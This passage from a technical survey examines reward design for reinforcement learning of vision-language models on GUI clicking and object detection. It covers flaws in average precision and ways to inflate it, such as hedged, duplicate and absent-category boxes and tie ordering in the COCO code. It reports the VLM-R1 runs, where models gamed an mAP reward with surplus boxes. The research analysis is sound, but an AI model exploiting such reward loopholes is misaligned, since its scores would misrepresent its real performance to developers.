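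Zeng and colleagues point out that rewards of this kind can give a wrong click a positive advantage. Suppose one click lands on the cup's centre, another lands 10 pixels outside its edge and two land on the dog. Under the exponential reward, the group's mean reward is 0.57 and the near miss has an advantage of +0.29, so training makes it more likely. Under the hit reward, its advantage would be −0.58. Near misses matter on a crowded toolbar, where a click 10 pixels outside "save" can land on "delete".

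Their fix keeps a hit only if its advantage is positive and a miss only if its advantage is negative. The update then uses the four remaining answers whose advantages are largest in absolute value. This would exclude the near miss in the example. The rule applies only to groups that contain both hits and misses. If every click in a group misses, the method samples more answers to try to get a hit. If those miss too, the nearest click can still be reinforced.

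### Whether the hit reward is really worse

The case for graded rewards rests largely on two comparisons. In *GUI-G²*, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 with the Gaussian reward and 87.4% with a hit reward. Restricting the Gaussian reward to clicks inside the box gave 88.4%, which suggests that the credit for misses did most of the work. Zeng and colleagues report these accuracies on the original ScreenSpot:

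| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hit reward | 74.4% |
| Squared distance | 85.5% |
| Exponential distance | 85.9% |
| Exponential distance, four largest advantages only | 86.7% |
| The same, with the sign rule | 88.1% |

These gaps are large, but both models scored lower after training with the hit reward than before any training. Tang and colleagues list the untrained model at 88.8%, above the 87.4% it reached with the hit reward. Zeng and colleagues list their larger model at 84.7% before training. This is almost certainly the model they compared, because the last row gives 88.1% and the smaller model finished at 82.1%. A reward that matches the benchmark's scoring rule should not lower a model's score by ten points. Something else probably went wrong in those runs, so they are a poor measure of what a hit reward can do.

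Elsewhere it works well. *GuirlVG* compares four combinations of answer format and reward after 500 training steps, on ScreenSpot:

| Answer | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | 79.9% |
| Box | IoU | 81.6% |
| Point | 1 if within 80 pixels of the centre | 82.7% |
| Point | 1 if inside the box | 83.4% |

The untrained model scored 72.6%. The plain hit reward gave the best result, but the comparison also changed the answer format and did not include a graded distance reward. Other settings affected accuracy more than the choice between the two point rewards. In a later configuration, sampling eight answers per prompt instead of six lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%.

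Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, compared graded rewards with the hit reward for Alibaba's family of screen agents. They found similar performance and kept the hit reward because it was simpler. The report gives no figures for this comparison. The resulting models reached up to 96.5% on ScreenSpot-v2, higher than any of the models above trained with graded rewards, but MAI-UI used larger models and far more data.

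A crude right-or-wrong reward can still teach a model a good deal. In *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model without annotations. They treated the model's most confident click as the target and counted other clicks as hits if they landed close to it. This raised the model's score on ScreenSpot-v2 from 88.1% to 92.1%, and learning only from the misses worked equally well. However, they trained on the benchmark's own screenshots, so the score is not comparable with the others.

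### Right clicks outside the box

A hit reward can also reject correct clicks, because web pages often offer several ways to do the same thing, such as a product's picture and its title, and the annotation marks only one of them. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges clicks by their effects. Its program carries out a click in a live web page, records the result (a new page, a dialog or a change on the screen) and compares it with the result of clicking the annotated target.

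They tested three strong models on a code-hosting site and an online shop. Of the clicks that fell outside the box, about one in five on the code-hosting site and one in three in the shop did exactly what the instruction asked. ScreenSpot-v2 contains only still images, so the researchers judged a sample of its rejected clicks by eye. They accepted 14.4% of those on web pages but about 1% of those on phones and desktops.

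If the box rule is wrong that often, correcting it might improve training. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,589 examples from the code-hosting site, once with the hit reward and once with an outcome reward, which also accepts the equivalent elements. They repeated each version with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. These are the average accuracies:

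| Test | Untrained | Hit reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting site, new page layouts | 78.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Online shop | 91.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 75.0% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| Mind2Web, a set of real web pages | 83.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% |

The first two tests score clicks by outcome and the last two by the annotated box. Neither reward had a consistent advantage, and both made the model slightly worse on the unfamiliar shop. The two rewards performed similarly, probably because the hit reward's errors were random. When a page had two equivalent links, the models chose the annotated one less than a third of the time, but the instruction did not indicate which one was annotated. Every trained model also reached the right outcome on all 96 test items of this kind, so the better reward could not have improved those outcomes.

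### What a one-point gain is worth

Across three seeds, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 varied by up to 1.3 points between runs with the hit reward and by up to 2.6 points between runs with the outcome reward. The difference between the two rewards was statistically significant in favor of the outcome reward with one seed (p = 0.03) and in favor of the hit reward with another (p = 0.02), so training with only one seed could have supported either conclusion.

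Yuan and colleagues then looked at 29 recent papers on GUI grounding. Across 58 comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier one of the same size, the median gap on ScreenSpot-v2 was 1.15 points. The new model led in 38 comparisons, but in 21 of those its lead was no larger than the effects that had reversed between seeds. None of the papers reported how much their results varied from run to run. Gains over the untrained model were larger, with a median of 4.0 points, so training helps.

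Several differences reported above fall within the same range. The sign rule in *FDC-Ground* added 1.4 points, the exponential formula beat the squared one by 0.4, and removing the second Gaussian term in *GUI-G²* lowered the score by 1.2. In *GuirlVG*, the hit reward beat the 80-pixel rule by 0.7. Any of these differences could be real, but a single run is not enough to establish that. The seed variation was measured on a small model with a short training run, and other set-ups may vary less.

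The baseline scores are uncertain too. For the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ScreenSpot-v2, Zeng and colleagues list 46.9%, Yuan and colleagues measured 75.0%, and *Learning from Reliable Negatives* gives 82.1%. A score reported as a 38.6-point improvement over the lowest baseline would be a 3.4-point improvement over the highest.

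## Why average precision tolerates extra predictions

When a prompt asks for every object of several types in an image, such as every cup and every dog, the reward must score a whole list of boxes. The standard score for such lists is average precision (AP), and some developers use it as the reward, as in the detection runs of VLM-R1. Researchers designed AP for detectors that attach a confidence to every box. Between 2018 and 2023, before AP became a common reward for language models, researchers described several ways to raise it without detecting objects any better.

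### Calculating AP

AP covers one category at a time, usually over a whole set of test images. Suppose that four images each contain one cup, and that a detector returns six boxes labelled "cup". The evaluator sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list. Each box takes the free cup that it overlaps most, provided their IoU is above a threshold, here 0.5. After each box, the evaluator calculates precision and recall for the list so far:

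| Rank | Confidence | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | finds a cup | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | false positive | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | finds a cup | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | finds a cup | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.20 | false positive | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.75 |

Plotted against recall, precision zigzags, because it drops at every false positive and recovers at the next hit. Interpolation smooths the curve by giving each level of recall the highest precision reached at that level or beyond it. The first quarter of the recall axis therefore gets a precision of 1 and the next two quarters get 0.75. The last quarter gets 0 because no box found the fourth cup. AP is the area under the smoothed curve:

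AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625

The most widely used version comes from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with its own evaluation code. According to *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018), the code samples the smoothed curve at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall and repeats the calculation for ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The average over thresholds and categories is the mean average precision, or mAP.

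This average excludes categories that have no true objects. The COCO code quoted in the forum thread *Precision and Recall missunderstanding* marks them with −1. This hardly matters on a large test set, because a false kite box in one image is evaluated together with the boxes from images that contain real kites. But a training reward usually scores one answer about one image. In the scene with the cup and the dog, mAP averages only those two categories, so boxes for a cat, a car or a kite do not change it.

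### Wrong boxes at the end of the ranking

Removing the last two boxes in the table would leave AP at 0.625, and adding a hundred more false positives below them would not change it either. The high-confidence false positive at rank 2, however, lowers AP by 0.125. If a seventh box at the bottom of the list matched the fourth cup, the precision there would be 4/7 and AP would rise to 0.77. An extra box at the end of the ranking can therefore raise AP but never lower it.

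*Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with ten predictions for ten true objects, one of them wrong. If the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, precision never gets above 0.9 and AP is 0.81. If it has the lowest confidence, AP is 0.90, the same as without it.

Hedging is their term for adding many low-confidence variants of a confident prediction, each with either a slightly different position or a different label. In one of their examples, three of four predictions are right and AP is 0.75. Adding eight shifted copies, one of which happens to match the fourth object, raises AP to 0.875, although the precision of the full list falls from 3/4 to 4/12.

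Some developers had built hedging into their detectors. DETR, a detector from 2020, makes 100 predictions per image and labels many of them "background". Its developers found that replacing each "background" label with the next most likely category raised mAP by two points, even though the detector then reported 100 objects in every image.

Extra predictions can also come from the way a detector removes duplicates. Detectors commonly use non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. A variant called Soft-NMS keeps the others but lowers their confidence. When Jena and colleagues compared the two on one model, Soft-NMS added 5 true positives and 286 false positives, and AP did not penalize the false ones.

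A model with a high AP can still produce output that is far from usable. In a synthetic test where each image showed ten identical nails, the segmentation model SOLOv2 reached an AP of 96.9% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but its F1 score was only 0.47 because it reported so many duplicates. The researchers' method for removing duplicates raised F1 to 0.99 and AP to 98.0%.

Hall and colleagues saw the same pattern on COCO's 5,000 validation images when they lowered the confidence a detector needed to report a box. Lowering this threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 raised the mAP of a detector called SSD-300 from 15.0% to 19.3%. By the researchers' own matching rule, false positives rose from 4,746 to 324,067, or from about one per image to about 65.

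This asymmetry is a fairly minor flaw for an ordinary detector, because AP measures how well the detector ranks its predictions, and users can discard boxes below any confidence threshold they choose. In training, however, it causes longer lists of predictions to receive slightly more reward on average.

### Trading boxes between categories

Benchmarks also limit the number of boxes per image to keep evaluation manageable. Detectors normally keep their most confident boxes, but Dave, Dollár and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) that a less intuitive selection can score higher.

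Their example has two categories and a limit of two boxes. A detector has found two objects of category A with a confidence of 1.0 and one of category B with a confidence of 0.8, and each confidence equals the probability that the box is correct. Reporting the two most confident boxes gives an AP of 1 for A and 0 for B, so the mean is 0.50. If the detector replaces one of the A boxes with the B box, the AP is 0.5 for A and 0.8 on average for B. The mean rises to 0.65, even though the B box is less likely to be correct than the A box it replaced.

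The researchers tried this on LVIS, a dataset with more than 1,200 categories and a limit of 300 boxes per image. They kept only the 10,000 most confident boxes of each category across the whole validation set, which freed space for rarer categories. With no change to the model, AP rose from 22.6 to 23.8, about as much as a typical new method gains, and AP for rare categories rose from 12.6 to 15.5. On COCO, which has only 80 categories, tripling the limit from 100 to 300 boxes raised AP by just 0.1.

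Dave and colleagues recommend replacing the limit on boxes per image with a limit per category across the dataset, so that boxes from one category no longer displace boxes from another. Many published improvements on LVIS did not carry over to the corrected score. Dave and colleagues also propose a pooled AP, which ranks the boxes of all categories in a single list. A confident false kite then lowers the score even if it does not displace the box for a real object.

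A language model rarely writes 100 boxes, but its answers also have a maximum length. Because mAP gives every category present in the image equal weight, finding the only kite raises the score as much as finding all twenty cups. A model near its length limit can therefore get a higher reward by trying a new category than by completing one it has started.

### One object with several labels

Hedging over labels is especially effective when the labels are descriptions. *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces OVDEval, a benchmark for detectors that search for whatever a text describes. Many of its prompts include wrong descriptions close to the right one, such as the same car in another colour or the same two objects joined by a different verb.

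Suppose an image shows a red car and a blue car, and a detector finds both but cannot tell which is which colour. It can put two boxes on each car, one labelled "red car" and one labelled "blue car". Each category then has one right box and one wrong box. Under COCO's interpolation, a category's AP is 1 if the right box ranks first and 0.50 if the wrong box does, so a random ranking averages 0.75. Yao and colleagues give the mAP as 0.50, which is the worst case, where the wrong box ranks first in both categories. If the detector instead guessed which car was red and gave each car one label, it would average 0.50.

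Their remedy, NMS-AP, first collects all boxes that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.5, whatever their labels. It then applies NMS to keep only the most confident of the overlapping boxes, and calculates AP as usual. For the two cars, the average score of a random ranking falls from 0.75 to 0.44. The next table gives some of the results on OVDEval.

| Detector | Test | AP | NMS-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
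| Grounding DINO | common objects | 55.3 | 52.5 |
| Grounding DINO | relationships | 35.3 | 10.7 |
| GLIP | negation | 51.8 | 29.3 |
| Detic | negation | 29.7 | 27.9 |

The scores for common objects hardly change, because a detector that recognizes a dog is unlikely to label it a car as well. For relationships, Grounding DINO loses more than two thirds of its score. Detic loses little, which Yao and colleagues attribute to its built-in NMS. *What "Not" to Detect* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for negated descriptions, because AP alone can credit a detector for boxing one dog as both "black dog" and "dog that is not black".

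Hosseini, Cipriano and colleagues (2024) point out in *ELSA* that NMS-AP can delete a correct box whose confidence is only slightly below the highest. They studied photographs of people in city streets, where several descriptions of one person can be true at once. Their alternative keeps all overlapping boxes with nearly the highest confidence and penalizes those whose labels contradict each other, such as "sitting" and "running". However, they choose the cut-off separately for each model to get its best balance of precision and recall, which could inflate some models' scores more than others'.

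### When every box has the same confidence

All these methods assume that the model provides confidences. A vision-language model that writes its boxes as text usually doesn't, so the reward code gives every box a confidence of 1, and all the boxes tie in the ranking.

The COCO code sorts boxes by confidence using merge sort, which keeps tied boxes in their output order. MMDetection, a popular detection toolkit, includes this step in *cocoeval mp* for the boxes in one image. The file *accumulate.rs* in vernier_core, a Rust reimplementation, documents the same sort for the combined list from all images. The code then adds up hits and false positives one box at a time instead of treating tied boxes as a group, so the order of the images can affect the benchmark AP of a model without confidences.

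This departs from the usual definition of AP. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2021) describes the precision-recall curve as having one point for each possible confidence threshold. If all confidences are equal, the curve has only one point. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam et al., 2020) concludes that AP then equals precision × recall, which does not depend on the order of the predictions. If an image contains one cup and the model predicts five boxes, of which only the first is correct, precision × recall is 0.2. The COCO code gives 1 for the same answer because recall is complete after the first box, but it gives 0.2 if the correct box comes last.

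The order also determines whether guessing pays. Suppose that a policy has narrowed the cup's position down to two places, one with a probability of 60% and the other with 40%. These are the expected rewards at a single IoU threshold:

| Answer | AP in the COCO code | Precision × recall |
|---|---|---|
| The likelier place only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both places, the likelier one first | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.5 |

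Hedging raises the reward in the COCO code and lowers it under precision × recall. It also helps when the policy has found the cup but not its exact edges. A cup box that is 20 pixels too far right has an IoU of 0.67 and passes four of COCO's ten thresholds, so it scores 0.4. If an exact box follows it, the second box is a hit at the other six thresholds, with a precision of 0.5, and the score rises to 0.7.

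Hall and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which a detector draws several perfect boxes around one object, all with full confidence. AP stayed at 100% however many duplicates they added. They note that the extra boxes could also be elsewhere in the image, as long as the right one came first.

The effect weakens with more objects, because the duplicates of one object come before the first box of the next and lower the precision there. The table shows the AP, calculated from its definition, for a category in which every object has two perfect boxes listed next to each other. Half of the boxes in every row are false positives.

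| True objects in the category | AP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.52 |

Hall and colleagues measured the same trend on COCO. With duplicates on all 5,000 images, mAP was only slightly higher than the share of correct boxes, but on the first 100 images it was much higher. Oksuz and colleagues likewise warn that interpolation distorts AP most for categories with few examples. The distortion is worst for a reward calculated on a single image, since many of its categories have only one object.

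NMS-AP does not solve the problem, because it relies on confidences to choose which box to keep. If all confidences are equal, a simple implementation keeps whichever overlapping box comes first. This removes duplicates on the cup but leaves the false positives elsewhere in the image.

### Proposed replacements and an empty answer

Jena and colleagues propose two measures of hedging. Duplicate confusion measures how many boxes of the same category overlap. It links two boxes if their IoU reaches a threshold t, and also connects boxes indirectly through chains of links. For m boxes, where box i has confidence τᵢ,

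duplicate confusion = (1/m) × the sum of τⱼ × cᵢⱼ ÷ τᵢ over all pairs of different boxes

A connection's strength cᵢⱼ is the lowest confidence along the chain between the two boxes. If several chains connect them, the strongest counts, and if none does, cᵢⱼ is 0. The final score is an average over several thresholds. When all confidences are 1, the formula gives the average number of other boxes each box is connected to, so five boxes on top of each other score 4.

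The second measure, naming error, matches each predicted box to the true object it overlaps most, regardless of label, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. It then counts the boxes with the wrong label and divides by the number of true objects. If an image contains only a cup and the answer boxes it as a cup, a cat and a kite, the naming error is 2.

Oksuz and colleagues propose a replacement for AP itself, the localisation recall precision (LRP) error. It runs from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for an answer without any match. With an IoU threshold of 0.5,

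LRP error = (sum of (1 − IoU) ÷ 0.5 over all true positives + false positives + false negatives) ÷ (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

In the LRP error, a false positive counts as much as a missed object, and a loosely placed box counts for part of that. Like AP, the LRP error is calculated for each category and then averaged. Unlike AP, it is also defined for a category with no true objects, where any predicted box gives an error of 1. For the answer with an exact dog box, a cup box 20 pixels too far right and an imaginary car, the errors are 0, 0.67 and 1, with a mean of 0.56. Removing the car lowers the mean to 0.33 but leaves the mAP at 0.70.

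The next table compares the measures on an image that contains only the cup. All boxes have a confidence of 1, and the boxes on the background do not overlap each other.

| Answer | mAP in the COCO code | LRP error | Duplicate confusion | Naming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact box five times | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Exact box, then four cup boxes on the background | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
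| Four cup boxes on the background, then the exact box | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact box labelled "cup" and again "cat" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| No boxes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An empty answer has no duplicate confusion and no naming error. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this for duplicate confusion, which does not use the ground truth, and warn against using it alone. A reward that used either measure as a penalty would also need to penalize missed objects. Duplicate confusion could also penalize correct answers, because two real dogs standing close together may have boxes that overlap enough to count as duplicates.

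The measures can also disagree about real models. Jena and colleagues tested several segmentation models on COCO, including SOLOv2 with their own method for removing duplicates, which compares each predicted mask with a map of the categories in the image:

| Model | AP | F1 | Duplicate confusion | Naming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 38.6 | 41.7 | 62.6 | 0.56 |
| SOLOv2 | 39.0 | 21.6 | 63.1 | 1.05 |
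| SOLOv2 with duplicates removed | 37.4 | 45.9 | 1.9 | 0.57 |
| QueryInst | 41.0 | 19.9 | 10.9 | 2.64 |

QueryInst has the highest AP but the lowest F1 and by far the highest naming error. However, its duplicate confusion is much lower than Mask R-CNN's, so it would look like one of the better models by that measure alone. Removing the duplicates from SOLOv2 more than doubled its F1 but lowered its AP by 1.6 points, so a developer who selected models by AP would have rejected the change.

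LRP error does not have this problem with empty answers, since a missed object produces the maximum error. But a wrong guess produces the same error as no answer. If a policy cannot find the cup, adding one cup box or ten does not increase the error, and any of them might match the cup.

Optimal LRP, a variant that Oksuz and colleagues recommend for detectors with confidences, also brings back some of AP's tolerance. It calculates the error at every possible confidence threshold and reports the lowest. Hall and colleagues showed that false boxes with a confidence of 90% then do not increase the error if the correct box has 100%, because the best threshold excludes them. If all confidences are fixed at 1, there is only one threshold, and false boxes do increase the error. A model that could write its own confidences could avoid this increase by marking its extra guesses as slightly less certain.

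## Detection rewards in training: listing every category

Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's performance on a whole dataset, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer. Susano Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google faced this problem in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023), before rule-based rewards spread to vision-language models. They wanted to train a detector to raise its mAP, but mAP is not a sum of scores for individual images, so they had to find a substitute that could be summed over images.

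Their detector wrote each box as six tokens: four coordinates, a category and a confidence. It first learned to imitate the COCO annotations. The researchers then used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO. The model samples two answers per image, and the update makes one of them more likely if it earns more than the other, and less likely if it earns less. The reward for an image was

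reward = true objects found − 0.3 × duplicate boxes

A duplicate is a box on an object that has already been matched to another box. The researchers reasoned that mAP should track this reward as long as the model ranked its boxes well, so they also trained the model to predict each box's IoU and used that prediction as the box's confidence score. They averaged the reward over several IoU thresholds and weighted categories by their frequency.

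Training with the substitute reward raised mAP from 39.2 to 54.3 and average recall with up to 100 boxes per image from 54.4 to 67.2. Susano Pinto and colleagues plotted reward and mAP on validation images throughout training and saw no significant divergence between them. They still warned that a model might exploit weaknesses in a reward.

One weakness of the formula is that it subtracts nothing for a box that touches no object. In the scene with the cup and the dog, two exact boxes earn 2, and adding boxes for a cat, a car and a kite that aren't there leaves the reward at 2. Two years later, a similar gap caused trouble in a vision-language model.

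### The VLM-R1 detection runs

VLM-R1 comes from Zhejiang University and the company Om AI Research. For detection, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the Description Detection Dataset (D³), which labels objects with phrases instead of single words. In each prompt, they listed the descriptions that applied to the image, plus one to three from other training examples, and told the model to answer "None" if it found no targets. They sampled eight answers per prompt and trained for two passes over the data. They applied no penalty for diverging from the reference model, unlike in the single-object training.

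The original reward was the mAP of a single answer, calculated with the COCO code and with every confidence set to 1. That code skips categories with no true object, so the reward did not penalize the model for drawing a box for a description that matched nothing in the image.

Suppose that 100 prompts all ask for kites, but only five of the images contain one. A policy boxes a kite in every image and places the box correctly in those five. Scoring each image separately leaves the 95 false boxes out of the calculation and gives each of the five real kites an AP of 1. Scoring all the images together counts 5 hits among 100 equally confident predictions, so the AP for kites is 0.05.

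A policy is rarely certain that an image contains no kite, and under this reward any chance above zero makes a kite worth guessing. If the image contains a cup, a dog and a barely visible kite, finding the kite as well as the other two raises mAP from 0.67 to 1. If there is no kite, the guess does not lower the reward.

### What the runs produced

Shen and colleagues compared three rewards: AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the full mAP, and odLength, which multiplies mAP by a penalty for surplus boxes. They tested the models on COCO images, leaving out categories with more than ten boxes, and always asked for all 80 categories. Precision and recall use an IoU threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the average NMS-AP on OVDEval, the benchmark with deliberately misleading descriptions.

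| Training | COCO mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Imitation | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| AP at 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| odLength | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Both plain rewards left the model worse than before training, even on the metric one of them was meant to optimize. According to a post by Om AI Lab, the model quickly reached high scores on the AP reward at 0.5 while its mAP in evaluation stayed poor, which counts as reward hacking even under narrow definitions.

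A score below the untrained model's does not by itself prove that the model exploited the reward. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO instead of D³, apparently with the odLength reward, the model also ended below its starting point, at 12.6. The last two rows of the table are much stronger evidence, because the only stated difference between their rewards is the penalty for surplus boxes, and adding it nearly doubled mAP.

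It is less clear which surplus boxes caused the problem. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the skipped categories, which fits the ten-point fall in precision. But their example of a hacked answer also contains many exact repeats of the same box, and Om AI Lab attributes the problem in its post to mAP's small penalty for false positives in general. The model could exploit both loopholes, and neither source gives separate counts of boxes for absent objects and repeated boxes.

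Recall also fell slightly under the plain rewards, although extra boxes alone cannot lower it. Long lists may have crowded out real objects or run into the length limit, but the published experiments did not test this.

The plain mAP run did improve on OVDEval's relationship descriptions, such as one person holding another's hand, from 13.1 to 15.9, although odLength reached 21.5. For celebrities, the score fell from 13.2 to 10.5 with plain mAP and rose to 55.0 with odLength. Imitation training reached 50.4 in the same category, so most of the odLength gain does not depend on reinforcement learning.

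The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Om AI Lab's post reports that odLength raised COCO mAP from 11.4 to 18.8, not 21.1. The post and the paper's text both give the final model's precision as 57.6, but the paper's table gives 67.3. All versions show an improvement.

### Longer answers

The clearest symptom during training was the length of the answers. Shen and colleagues show that answers grew much longer under the AP reward at 0.5, especially without the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Under the odLength reward, answers stayed short and stable in length.

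*Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), an article about the team's experiments, gives token counts for an earlier run on COCO with the plain mAP reward. The averages exclude answers of 3,000 tokens or more, which the last column counts separately.

| Model | COCO mAP | Average tokens | Answers of 3,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.7 | 140 | 281 |
| Imitation | 25.5 | 192 | 238 |
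| Reinforcement learning, mAP reward | 23.5 | 241 | 534 |

These mAP scores are higher than those in the later paper, perhaps because the prompts named fewer absent categories. Imitation training also made answers longer, but it raised mAP and reduced the number of runaway answers. A longer list can mean that a model finds more objects. After reinforcement learning, answers were 72% longer on average, but the score had not improved.

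Another run from the same article suggests that the model also adds repeated or misplaced boxes, not just boxes for absent categories. Each training image had a single box, and the reward was also plain mAP. On the same test set, precision fell from 70.1 for the untrained model to 55.0 after training, while recall rose from 47.7 to 49.5. With only one object to find, boxes after the correct one don't lower the reward, so we would expect a large drop in precision. The article instead describes the result as a trade-off between kinds of training data.

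With odLength, Shen and colleagues also noticed a change in the model's reasoning. In an example from Om AI Lab, the model was given eight descriptions and a photograph of a tennis court. It first wrote that only the tennis-related objects were present and that there were no swans, apples or volleyballs, and then boxed three targets. The researchers call this an "aha moment" because nobody had trained the model to filter the list first. They do not report how often the model reasoned this way or whether its boxes depended on it. The reward did favor leaving out absent objects, since adding one box for each of the five absent descriptions would have cut it to three eighths.

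### Testing odLength on the cup and the dog

The odLength reward is

reward = mAP × min(1, true boxes ÷ predicted boxes)

An answer with no more boxes than the annotation keeps its full mAP. Each box beyond that number reduces the reward. The next table applies the formula to the scene, assuming that boxes for real objects are exact.

| Answer | mAP | Factor | odLength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
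| Cup, cat | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cup, cat, car | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Cup, cat, dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cup, dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cup, dog, cat, car, kite | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cup and dog, five times each | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Listing every category now gets a lower reward than finding the cup and stopping, but the policy still has some incentive to guess. If it has found only the cup, it can add a second box without lowering its reward, because the image contains two objects. If that second box is wrong, adding a third for the dog raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.67 when the third box is correct and lowers it to 0.33 when it is wrong. The third box therefore raises the expected reward only if it is correct more than half the time. Under plain mAP, any chance above zero would be enough.

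The threshold is even higher if the second box might be right, because if it is, a third box lowers a perfect score. If the second and third boxes are both guesses at the dog's position, the third never raises the reward. A hit after a miss in the same category gives the dog category an AP of only 0.5, so the best result is 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50, the same as without the third box.

When every object has a different category and each box is simply right or wrong, the formula reduces to

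odLength = right boxes ÷ the larger of the predicted and true counts

Once the model has predicted as many boxes as the annotation contains, another box raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct exceeds the share of correct boxes so far. A wild guess therefore lowers the expected reward more for a policy whose boxes are mostly correct than for one whose boxes are mostly wrong.

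Several later projects use similar formulas. Like *TARS*, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides by the larger count, and it explicitly matches boxes to objects to stop a policy from collecting reward with near-identical boxes. *Artemis* multiplies its detection reward by a factor that favours the right number of boxes. *RT-RMOT* (2026), a system for tracking objects in colour and thermal video, divides its overlap score by a power of the number of predicted boxes and adds a term for the share of true objects found.

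### Free guesses and unlabelled objects

The odLength factor depends on how many boxes an answer contains, not on whether they are right, so the policy can add one wrong box for each object it misses without lowering its reward. In the scene, that allows at most one or two wrong boxes. In a picture of twenty cups where the policy finds five, it can add fifteen guesses, provided that the correct boxes come first.

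Hedging over labels can also raise the reward again when the policy misses an object. Suppose a policy locates a dog accurately but can't tell whether it is a dog or a cat. If the dog is the only object in the image, choosing one label earns 0.5 on average. Giving both labels earns the same, because the mAP is 1 and the factor is 0.5. If the image also contains a cup that the policy has missed, choosing one label earns 0.25 on average, while giving both earns 0.5 because the second label no longer lowers the factor.

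The policy has no access to the true count, so it cannot use this slack precisely. But it can get a higher average reward over many images by filling its list up to about the number of objects such scenes usually contain.

The factor can also penalize correct answers. If the annotators overlooked a second cup in the image, a policy that boxes the dog and both cups gets 0.67 instead of 1. Plain mAP would not penalize the extra cup if it came after the annotated one.

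How much this matters depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues chose D³ partly because its annotations are complete, but other datasets have gaps. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026) combines six datasets of rubbish on conveyor belts, in streets and on water. In two of the conveyor datasets, background material similar to the labelled objects can remain unlabelled, so detectors lose points for correct boxes. If annotators miss objects at random, odLength adds noise and makes the policy more cautious. If they consistently leave out background objects, the policy can learn to ignore them too.

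Shen and colleagues acknowledge that odLength may reduce recall somewhat. They also trained versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and precision rose much more than recall in both.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 54.7 | 74.5 | 33.4 | 41.2 |
| 32 billion | 57.3 | 74.0 | 47.6 | 48.7 |

Recall still improved in both models. A different reward might have improved it more, but no run tested this at these sizes.

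### Penalties for length and repetition

*Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* trained models on OVDEval and tested them on COCO images with at most ten objects. Before adopting odLength, the team tried to control long answers through the text itself.

| Reward | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP at 0.5 | 27.1 | 70.2 | 58.1 |
| mAP | 27.4 | 71.1 | 57.9 |
| Weighted sum | 27.5 | 71.3 | 57.7 |
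| Weighted sum and cosine term | 29.3 | 77.0 | 59.1 |
| Weighted sum, cosine and repetition terms | 28.8 | 77.1 | 58.0 |

The weighted sum combines the IoU of matched boxes with a completeness score, which is 1 minus the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Unlike plain mAP, it penalizes boxes for absent categories, yet the model trained with it scored only 0.1 points higher. Such a small gain is surprising if absent categories were the main problem, but the results don't include the untrained model's score on this test or the number of absent categories in the training prompts.

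The cosine term favours short responses when the answer is right and longer ones when it is wrong. It raised precision by 5.6 points and recall by 1.4. The term applies to the whole response, so it can shorten the reasoning as well as the list of boxes. In one example with four plastic chairs, the model's entire reasoning was the number 4. In another, its entire reasoning before boxing an iron door was the word "image".

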